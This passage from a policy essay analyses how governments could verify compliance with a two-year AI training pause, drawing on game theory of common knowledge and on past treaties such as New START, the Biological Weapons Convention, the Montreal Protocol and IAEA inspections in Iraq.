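The two-year pause could fail in the same way as the neighbours' agreement about their lawns. Even if both governments comply, Washington might think Beijing suspects it of cheating, and so expect Beijing to quit. Washington would then need some assurance about what Beijing believes, which it could get if both governments had the same evidence and each knew the other had it. Showing the evidence to the rest of the world would go further than this and have its own drawbacks.

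### How a fact becomes common knowledge

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full account of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), a book about how people come to follow shared customs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains, Lewis started from a public event, such as an announcement. The event makes a fact common knowledge in a group if:

1. everyone in the group knows that the event happened;
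2. anyone who knows this can tell that everyone else knows it too;
3. anyone who knows this can infer the fact from it.

The members must also know that they share the background information and standards of reasoning needed to reach the same conclusion. Nobody has to think through an endless chain of "I know that you know that I know", because the chain follows from these conditions.

A joint report signed by American and Chinese inspectors at a televised ceremony would easily meet conditions 1 and 2, but condition 3 is harder to meet. If Chinese officials thought a disguised training run could fool the inspectors, they would not infer from a clean report that the United States was complying. The promise in China's account of the September summit that AI will stay under human control also fails condition 3, because each government could infer something different from it.

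Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because his account doesn't guarantee that the shared belief is true. Two governments could both trust a false report, and their pause would last until one of them found out.

An announcement can change what people do even if it tells them nothing new. Suppose two diners both have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped her face. Both diners already knew that somebody was messy, but neither knew that the other knew. Neither moves at the first ring, so each realises that the other must see a messy face, which can only be her own. At the second ring, both wipe their faces.

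The economist Robert Aumann gave common knowledge a mathematical definition in 1976. It starts from a list of possible situations and asks which of them each party can tell apart. Suppose there are four:

| Situation | Is Beijing complying? | Has Washington confirmed it? | Has Beijing received Washington's message saying so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No, the message went astray |
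| 3 | Yes | No | No message sent |
| 4 | No | No | No message sent |

Washington cannot tell situation 1 from situation 2, because it does not know whether its message arrived. It also cannot tell 3 from 4, and Beijing cannot tell 2 from 3. To apply Aumann's definition, we start with the real situation and add every situation that either party could confuse with it. We then add every situation that either party could confuse with those, and so on until there are none left to add. A fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every situation on the resulting list.

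If the real situation is 1, the list grows to include 2, then 3, and finally 4, where Beijing is cheating. Beijing's compliance is therefore not common knowledge, even though Washington knows that Beijing complies and Beijing knows that Washington knows. Washington cannot rule out that Beijing never got the message and thinks Washington still has doubts. If both governments had signed a reliable joint report, neither could confuse the real situation with one in which Beijing was cheating, and the list would grow no further.

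Aumann's definition assumes that each party knows what the other can find out. Intelligence agencies try hard to hide what they can find out, so the definition fits secret monitoring between governments poorly and inspections under agreed procedures much better.

### The electronic mail game

Exchanging messages may not bring two governments close enough to common knowledge. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which even a very long exchange fails. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner at whichever branch of a restaurant their favourite chef is working in. He is at branch A with a probability of 51% and at branch B with a probability of 49%. If they meet where he is, each gets 2. If they meet at the wrong branch, or if one of them goes to A alone, she gets nothing. If one of them goes to B alone, she loses 4 because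 of a parking fee. When the chef is at B, going there is like restraint in a pause, since it is best if both do it and worst for anyone who does it alone.

Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If he is at B, her computer emails Joanna's, which replies automatically. Lizzi's computer confirms the reply, Joanna's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is. If that chance is 1%, an average of 99 messages get through before one is lost.

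Rubinstein proved that both will go to A anyway, however many messages have arrived, as long as Lizzi goes to A when the chef is there. The proof works upward from the case with no messages:

1. Suppose Joanna has received nothing. The chef is most likely at A and Lizzi with him, so Joanna goes to A.
2. Suppose Lizzi has sent her email and received no reply. Either her email went astray or Joanna's reply did. The email is slightly more likely to be the one that failed, because Joanna's computer could reply only if the email arrived. So the chance that Joanna received nothing and went to A is slightly better than even. Going to B would be worth at most about ½ × 2 − ½ × 4 = −1 to Lizzi, and going to A is worth 0. She goes to A.
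3. Suppose Joanna has received the email and replied, but has received no confirmation. Her reply is slightly more likely to have gone astray than Lizzi's confirmation. If it did, Lizzi has had no reply and goes to A. So Joanna goes to A too.

The same reasoning applies after a hundred messages, because whoever is waiting for the next one thinks it slightly more likely than not that her last message failed.

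The result depends on how sure the players need to be. With these payoffs, Lizzi should go to B only if she is at least two-thirds sure that Joanna will be there, and a missing reply leaves her a little under 50% sure. If the players needed to be less than 50% sure and messages seldom failed, they could meet at B even without a reply. In the worked example based on Carlsmith's numbers, two governments that only moderately minded the other leading needed 37% confidence and could escape the trap, while two more hostile governments needed 69% and could not.

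Unlike Lizzi and Joanna, treaty partners can also talk face to face and decide repeatedly whether to hold back, so one government can sometimes see what the other does before committing itself further. Real people would probably trust a long exchange. Rubinstein thought his result was counterintuitive, and that most people would expect a player who had seen 17 messages to go to B. The philosopher Harvey Lederman attributes the gap between the proof and this expectation to the proof's assumption that both players' perfect rationality is common knowledge. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other will go to B regardless, a few messages are enough.

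The game is still a useful warning about how governments communicate. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, showed that the problem can persist when more than two players hold public meetings but never all meet together. Separate talks between Washington and Beijing, Beijing and Brussels, and Brussels and Washington might therefore do less than a single meeting of all three. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, instead of leaving one to tell the other. If the mediator's messages fail rarely enough, the players can choose the riskier and more rewarding action. An international inspectorate that sent the same findings to every party at the same time would be such a mediator.

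### Common belief instead of common knowledge

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, offered a weaker standard that parties can meet. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on without end. If p is 90%, each party can have up to 10% doubt at every step.

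This is enough for cooperation if p is at least as high as every party's confidence threshold. Suppose that whenever inspectors deliver a clean report, each government is at least 90% sure that the other has received and accepted it. Suppose also that each plans to hold back whenever it has accepted such a report. Then each is at least 90% sure that the other will hold back, and if neither needs to be more than 90% sure, both do best by holding back as planned.

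In the email game, a single message can coordinate people better than a long exchange of confirmations. Suppose Lizzi's computer sends one email with a 1% chance of failure, and nobody replies. Lizzi is then 99% sure that Joanna has the email, and Joanna, if she has it, is certain where the chef is, so they can safely meet at B. With automatic replies they exchange far more information, but one of them always ends up waiting for a reply that never comes, and she is less than 50% sure that her last message arrived. Governments seeking reassurance may therefore do better with one very reliable notice than with a long series of acknowledgements.

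Monderer and Samet's standard is still hard for treaty partners to meet. Each has to know roughly how confident the other must be before it will hold back, and governments have good reasons to conceal this, since admitting that they would hold back on weak evidence could invite cheating. Each also has to expect the other to act on the shared belief. In a stag hunt, two governments can both believe a clean report and still race because each expects the other to.

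Lederman argues that strict common knowledge is impossible. In his example, Alice and Bob are looking at a toy boat whose mast is 300 centimetres tall. Because eyesight is imprecise, Alice must allow that the mast may look 299 centimetres tall to Bob, that Bob would then have to allow that it may look 298 to Alice, and so on. After enough steps, this reasoning implies that they lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than one metre. Another philosopher, Immerman, replied that the argument fails in many ordinary cases, for example if both know that no masts are between one and three metres tall. The dispute matters less for treaties if common p-belief is enough, because an agreement can then work even if each side has some doubt about what the other has seen.

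### How a joint report could save a pause

Suppose Washington is 90% sure that Beijing is complying with the pause. It thinks there is only an even chance that Beijing is sure of Washington, and it expects Beijing to quit if it is unsure. If the two matters are independent, Washington's confidence that Beijing will go on complying is

0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

If Washington needs 69% confidence, it should quit, even though it is 90% sure that Beijing has kept its word so far. Washington's confidence must lie between 40% and 50%, whether or not the two matters are independent.

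Now suppose inspectors from both countries visit data centres in both and sign a joint report that finds no violations. Washington learns nothing new about Beijing's conduct from the report, but becomes 95% sure that Beijing is now satisfied with American compliance. Washington's confidence rises to 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, well above what it needs. Spending the same effort on better satellites would have helped much less, because even perfect knowledge of Beijing's current conduct would have raised the original 45% only to 50%.

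Washington might get a similar result without a joint report by letting Chinese inspectors into the data centre in Texas and watching how Beijing responded. Neither approach requires showing the evidence to anyone outside the two governments. But if the inspectors in a joint inspection disagreed in front of both governments, each government would know that the other now had grounds for doubt, and a suspicion that each had been willing to overlook might end the pause.

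### When each side has its own alarm

In the theory of repeated games, monitoring is public when all the players see the same signal, even if the signal is sometimes wrong. It is private when each player sees its own signal. Monitoring can be public in this sense even if outsiders know nothing about the signal.

The earlier calculation of how much detection deters cheating assumed public monitoring, with both governments stopping cooperation after the same alarm. Intelligence agencies produce private signals, which can leave the governments disagreeing about whether there was a breach. Suppose both are complying, and each government's agencies have a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other is cheating. If these errors are independent, the chance that exactly one government gets a false alarm is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, while the chance that both do is 0.25%. If only Washington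 gets a false alarm and resumes training, Beijing knows it did nothing wrong and has seen no alarm of its own, so it will probably regard Washington as the cheater.

Private signals also make threats harder to carry out. Suppose the threat of punishment works so well that Washington expects Beijing to comply. If Washington then receives a private alarm, it should conclude that the alarm is probably false and that ending the pause would end a good agreement for no reason. But if Washington ignores such alarms, Beijing can cheat safely. A shared alarm avoids this problem. If each government expects the other to stop cooperating after it, neither wants to be the only one still complying, so both end the pause even if they suspect the alarm is false.

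Players can still cooperate with private signals if, for example, the signals are accurate and nearly always agree, or the players regularly tell each other what they have seen. But governments may not tell the truth. One that wanted to leave the pause could invent an alarm, and one that had a real alarm might keep quiet to protect a spy. A joint commission helps most if it can check the governments' claims against its own evidence, such as readings from meters that both sides have inspected.

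The case for relying on national intelligence alone has a serious weakness. Each government may be able to learn what the other is doing, but they would still lack a shared account of what happened. They need that account to punish cheating without appearing to start the race themselves.

### Why outsiders might need to know

Voters, legislators and company staff can punish a government for breaking a promise only if they find out. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), note that studies of human rights typically find that public condemnation pushes governments to comply. In an AI pause, public pressure would presumably constrain Washington more than Beijing, which has less to fear from its press and faces no opposition party.

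Punishment often depends on other countries. If the United States accused China of cheating and wanted Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to stop supplying China with chips and chipmaking machines, those three governments would want to know that the accusation was true. Each would also want to know that the others were convinced, since it would lose business if it alone stopped selling.

The political scientist Michael Chwe modelled this kind of problem using people deciding whether to join a revolt. His model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also applies to AI companies. Suppose four companies are arranged in a square, and each is willing to slow down if at least three of the four do. Each knows that its two neighbours are willing, but not whether the company opposite is. Every company therefore knows that at least three are willing, counting itself. Yet none slows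 down, because each knows that its neighbours lack information about one another and might not act. If three of the companies all talk to each other, their willingness becomes common knowledge among them, and those three can slow down together.

Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) explains public ceremonies in a similar way. People who watch a parade see that everyone else is watching too. A signing ceremony or a televised inspection could create the same shared awareness for an AI agreement, if it showed something informative.

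### Two letters from AI company staff

Employees of AI companies have tried to create common knowledge in this way. In a February 2026 open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand people signed. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company ruled out the use of its models for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

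The signatories thought that officials were exploiting each company's fear that a rival would yield first. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. The situation resembles Chwe's square of companies. The letter could show staff at each company that staff at the other were willing to refuse. But the decision was up to executives, and Google could learn little from a thousand employees' signatures about what OpenAI's executives would agree to.

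The July letter had more senior support. It launched on 28 July with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it. In the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

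It probably did, within limits. Amodei's worries were already well known before July, but rival companies could now see his name beside those of their own senior staff. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Daniel Kokotajlo, an outsider, became substantially more optimistic about how AI development would go, largely because of the letter.

It is less clear what became common knowledge. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, thinks it is deliberately ambiguous about the risks so that people with different views could sign. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean either the models' present misbehaviour or the replacement of humanity. By Lewis's third condition, a vague statement can establish only what every reader would infer from it. Here, that is roughly that many senior people want the option of slowing down.

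Support was also uneven. Mowshowitz quotes a count, using workforce sizes from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing. A competitor reading the list could learn that many of its rivals' staff shared its worries, but that staff at one rival had not said so.

The two letters matter before any agreement exists, because companies that know they share a concern may be readier to negotiate. Neither letter is evidence of compliance. A chief scientist can sincerely want a way to slow down while still training a larger model, since nobody has yet agreed to stop. Once companies had an agreement, they would need evidence about their rivals' conduct to keep it.

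### When publicity weakens a rule

Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing violations can destroy the rule it is meant to protect, for two reasons. Governments that learn of many violations may conclude that breaking the rule carries less stigma than they had thought. And a government that learns that a dangerous neighbour has broken the rule may break it too, in self-defence.

In one model, a well-informed state discovers a violation and must decide whether to reveal it. Its best choice depends on whether exposure would make the violator back down and whether other states would respond with violations of their own.

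| | Violator would back down | Violator would not back down |
|---|---|---|
| Others are unlikely to follow | Reveal | Reveal |
| Others are likely to follow | Reveal | Hide |

Carnegie and Carson examined thirteen cases in which the United States knew of a nuclear weapons programme, counting Iraq before and after 1990 separately. The United States hid what it knew in five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. These were the five cases in which American officials thought that the violator would not give way and that others might follow.

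By 1969 the American government had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Officials feared that Arab governments would seek their own weapons or Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries further away would be less likely to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself," wrote Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. That September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the arsenal secret. Egypt's president had been warning of a possible Israeli bomb since 1960, and the *New York Times* reported on the arsenal in 1970. American officials expected such leaks. They wanted to keep the weapon from becoming "an established international fact", in effect common knowledge, even if many governments suspected that it existed.

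South Korea, by contrast, depended on American trade, aid and protection, so American officials expected pressure to work. They quietly told potential nuclear suppliers about the programme and leaked it to newspapers. In January 1976 South Korea suspended its negotiations for a plutonium extraction plant, and that December it suspended its whole formal weapons programme.

The cases are good evidence of what American officials believed, because Carnegie and Carson drew on declassified documents that the officials never meant to publish. They are weaker evidence that the officials were right, since nobody knows how many countries would have built weapons if Washington had exposed Israel. In some cases officials also had other motives for silence. Carnegie and Carson concede this about Pakistan, although they point out that India and Iraq were not American allies. They also count private briefings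 to other governments as publicity, so their findings are more relevant to what to tell other states than to what to tell voters.

Under their model, AI violations would often be better kept secret. Inspectors can stop a forbidden training run while it is still going, but once it has finished, the violator can copy the trained AI and keep the knowledge gained. If the violator were a smaller country and a dozen others were thinking of starting similar projects, Washington and Beijing might both prefer to deal with it quietly. Secrecy would be less useful in a pause between only those two, because the government that discovers a violation is the one most likely to respond to it.

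Habitual silence also has a drawback. If governments know that the best-informed state sometimes hides violations, they can no longer take the absence of bad news as a sign that everyone is complying. Carnegie and Carson's model implies that some might then break the rule because they fear violations that never happened. They suggest that the International Atomic Energy Agency's powers grew after 1990 partly because the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme had caused such fears. An international body with many members is less able than a single government to hide what it finds.

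### Who needs to see what

The email game and common p-belief are reasons to share evidence among the parties that have to show restraint, but not to inform anyone else. For the two-year pause, Washington and Beijing need the same findings at about the same time, and each needs to see that the other has accepted them. Private monitoring is another reason to share evidence between them, because two governments with different evidence may not agree on who broke the deal.

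Countries that would have to help punish a cheater need to know the inspectors' verdict and have enough reason to trust it. They seldom need the evidence behind it, which could expose trade secrets, military weaknesses or the identity of a spy. Carnegie and Carson's warning applies most strongly to these countries, since they are the ones that might respond to a violation by starting projects of their own.

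Only the argument from domestic pressure requires telling the general public anything, and it too requires only a verdict on compliance. Citizens can put pressure on their government if they know what it promised and whether inspectors think it has complied, without seeing a floor plan of its data centres. The argument applies only where public pressure has some effect on the government.

Inspectors cannot easily publish good verdicts and hide bad ones. If they announced every three months that both countries were complying, then skipped a quarter, everyone would guess why. The parties could instead give a suspected violator a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to explain or stop before the inspectors published their verdict. A party that stopped in time would do less to encourage others to cheat. But 60 days is long enough to finish a large training run, so inspectors would need the power to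 halt the suspicious work while the parties talked.

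## What earlier agreements show

Governments have faced the choice between inspectors, trust and their own intelligence services before, in agreements on several kinds of weapons and one family of industrial chemicals. None of these agreements closely resembles a two-year AI pause, but they show what happened when parties could see each other's conduct well, badly or hardly at all.

### Nuclear limits with and without inspectors

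The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, in an agreement known as SALT I. Each side counted the other's missile silos from satellites rather than sending inspectors, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the later success to better satellites.

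Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 kilometres. Satellites were not enough to verify this, because the missiles were smaller than intercontinental ones and their mobile launchers could move at night. So inspectors watched nearly 2,700 missiles being destroyed, and each country kept a team outside a missile factory in the other.

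Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American intelligence seems to have caught a violation without inspectors, but years of complaints did not end it. The think tank NIPP (2026) argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. In this case it did eventually act, but only by withdrawing in 2019, which ended the treaty.

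The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Satellite images can show how many missiles a country has but not how many warheads each one carries, so both sides declared their totals twice a year. When American inspectors visited a Russian base, the Russians told them how many warheads were on each missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year, and the risk of exposure discouraged false declarations.

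The two countries agreed to stop the visits in 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, and the visits never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, largely over American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data, but it promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data.

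American officials could still learn a good deal. In the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), they expressed high confidence that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But they judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number. They could not certify that Russia was complying, though they did not find that its conduct threatened American security. They acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number of warheads.

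FAS's *The Aftermath* notes that the possible excess was detected through national technical means. But such knowledge may not last. An earlier State Department report, quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*, warned that American confidence "will diminish over time" without verification.

A small excess of warheads mattered little because a dangerous excess would have been much larger. FAS estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200–300 to those on submarines. An AI agreement might not have such a margin, because a single hidden training run above the cap in MIRI's draft treaty could produce a dangerous system.

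This is the closest thing on record to a test of whether limits can last without inspections, and the limits held, at least roughly, for three years. But it was an easy test because both countries had planned their forces around the treaty's limits and gave up little by complying. They had also carried out more than 300 inspections before 2020, which gave analysts a baseline that a new AI agreement would lack.

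New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, and that President Trump had called this a good idea but never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. A State Department official said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep them, according to the news report *State Department Official*. Russia's restraint therefore depends on what it believes about American missiles, and it no longer has declarations or inspections to inform that belief.

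The Pentagon has since been planning guidance that could weaken the case for a larger American long-range force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But their joint statement included no steps toward limits, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable.

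### A ban on biological weapons that nobody checked

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, promise never to develop, make or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

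Other governments had clues, including an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some respected Western scientists found this explanation plausible. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues could not map where the victims had been until the early 1990s, when they found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, had already defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

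This case is the strongest argument against relying on good faith. None of the innocent explanations that Chayes and Chayes offer for broken promises fits it well, because the Soviet government understood the rule, had the means to obey it and did not need more time. The case also weakens the argument that a large secret project would soon leak, since this one stayed mostly hidden for about fifteen years. However, the Soviet Union was a much more closed society than the United States or even present-day China.

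Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his Soviet colleagues had assumed that the United States was running a secret programme too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites and found that they had stopped weapons work long before. Alibek had an obvious reason to describe his past work as defensive, and Soviet leaders might have wanted the weapons anyway. Still, the United States had given up its programme in 1969, and this had done little to reassure the Soviet side.

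Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vaccine plants and weapons plants use much of the same equipment. British and American experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 came away convinced that the work was offensive, but their hosts admitted nothing. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would endanger the secrets of its companies and its biological defence programme without reliably catching cheats.

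### The factories that broke the ozone treaty

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to end nearly all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. They report their own production, and no international inspectors check their factories. But anyone with the right instruments can measure how much CFC-11 is in the air.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues found that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but only about half as fast after 2012 as in the previous decade. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Old refrigerators and foam leak CFC-11 for decades, but these leaks could not easily explain a sudden rise. Governments had reported almost no new production since 2006, so someone was probably making the gas without reporting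 it.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced part of the global increase to eastern China. Monitoring stations on a South Korean island and a Japanese one recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. The researchers combined these readings with weather models and estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was 40–60% of the global increase, and most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the source of the rest because much of the world is too far from a suitable station.

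Meanwhile, investigators from an environmental group had found Chinese foam makers who openly said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government inspected factories, shut down illegal production and tightened its monitoring. In 2021 two more teams reported that the rise in emissions had largely reversed. Global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to their 2008–2012 average, and eastern China's were about 10,000 tonnes lower than in 2014–2017.

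Supporters of the good-faith view can claim much of this as a success. There is no good evidence that the Chinese government ordered or approved the production, and it responded to publicity and diplomatic pressure without being sanctioned. But the pressure depended on measurements that no government could withhold. Every party could read the same published findings, which brought them much closer to common knowledge than a secret intelligence report would have.

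The main difficulty in applying this to AI is that a training run releases nothing into the air that identifies it, and its waste heat looks like that of any other computing. The scientists also took about six years to notice the increase and another year to trace it, which is more than three times the length of the two-year pause. The delay was tolerable for the ozone layer because the damage built up slowly.

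### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Before 1991, inspectors mainly checked that the nuclear material a government had declared was still where it belonged. They had few ways to find out whether the government had more.

Iraq used this gap. Inspectors regularly visited the declared material at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while scientists in other buildings there worked on the secret weapons programme. Iraq also built enrichment plants elsewhere. One method used giant magnets to separate uranium. American scientists had used it during the Second World War but had long since abandoned it as inefficient, and few people were looking for it.

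American intelligence also greatly underestimated Iraq's programme, although officials knew that Iraq wanted a bomb. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the target list included two nuclear sites on the eve of the war in January 1991. Inspectors later found more than twenty. They succeeded because Iraq had lost the war and the UN had given them the right to go almost anywhere. Even then, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away.

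The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A government that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, related research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for some buildings at a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of uranium. In 2003 they found enriched uranium this way at a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had renovated the building before letting them take samples.

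More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Nobody can know whether it would have exposed Iraq's programme in the 1980s, though inspectors would have had a much better chance. For an AI pause, inspecting declared sites would not be enough to prove compliance. If China opened all its declared data centres and inspectors found nothing wrong, the United States would know about as much as the IAEA knew about Iraq in 1990, unless someone was also looking for undeclared data centres.

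### Inspections that help an attacker

Governments often refuse to give inspectors more access, even though it would make cheating harder. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse because inspectors learn more than whether a government is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned weapons, for example, may also learn how to attack it.

Coe and Vaynman model one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. In slightly simplified notation, the first state has no reason to cheat if

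δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the new weapon in one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the other side can offer these savings as a reward for complying. G is how much better off the cheater is with the weapon than if it is caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ again discounts the future. The left side is the reward that the cheater can expect to lose, either because monitoring exposes the effort or because success reveals it. The right side is the cheater's expected gain.

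Monitoring has to be good enough to satisfy this condition, which sets a minimum for τ. The minimum is higher if the weapon is very valuable or a state can build it quickly. τ also has a maximum, because beyond some level of openness the inspecting state would gain more by using what it had learned to attack or arm than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

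Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether the other state was complying, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But they assume that a cheater cannot get far before the other side notices and reacts. This assumption is reasonable for battleships but much less so for a large stock of AI chips, which could finish a forbidden training run in hours or days.

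Their evidence comes partly from the same Iraqi government, after the 1991 war. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Many disputes were about Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, and recordings of his meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

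The case does not fit the theory perfectly, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to dislike permanent inspections. But it is still a strong warning against treating a refusal to open a site as proof of cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to doing this when they suggest that a rival's refusal to negotiate would confirm its bad intentions.

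Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Smaller violations, like the oversized Japanese cruiser *Atago*, could escape notice, but the British Admiralty thought only large ones would matter. To limit aircraft, governments would have needed inspectors who could tell military production from civilian. Britain refused inspections partly because they would reveal how low its military stocks were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials worried about allies seeing this as well as enemies, since France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

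The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes agree on inspections despite the risk of exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at any site connected with missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets. The later American plan gave inspectors access to one missile factory, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had decided that their generals objected to inspectors more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Both sides accepted that some violations might go undetected.

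Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem arose in some very important negotiations. It may not have caused all of that spending, since some of those negotiations might have failed for other reasons.

### Would opening AI data centres be easier?

AI has two of the features that Coe and Vaynman associate with safer inspections. Private companies run most of the largest data centres, and satellites can already find most of these centres because they are few and large. Inspectors would therefore reveal little by confirming a location.

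But inspectors could see far more valuable things inside a data centre than at a missile base. An inspector with enough access might copy the AI model itself or the methods used to make it, whereas a missile inspector cannot leave with a missile. Data centres may also process customers' private data or do work for the armed forces, and details of their power supply and cooling would be useful to anyone planning sabotage.

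Civilian and military AI are also very hard to separate. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and both the armed forces and the economy depend on it heavily. Data centres seem to meet both conditions.

How bad depends on what the agreement limits:

| Limit | What inspectors need to establish | What else they might learn |
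|---|---|---|
| All large AI chips stay off | The chips have no power | How many chips there are, of what type, and how the site is laid out |
| A maximum number of chips | The chips match the register | The same, plus how fast the party is expanding |
| A maximum size for training runs | What the working chips are doing | Possibly training methods, models, customers' data and military work |
| A ban on certain research | What researchers are working on | Nearly everything the company knows |

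A complete halt would thus be the easiest to inspect safely, although it would require the parties to give up the most. The conflict is much worse for a cap on training runs that lets other computing continue, which many governments would presumably prefer. A device that revealed the size of a run but nothing about the model would help in the same way as the sensor at the missile factory.

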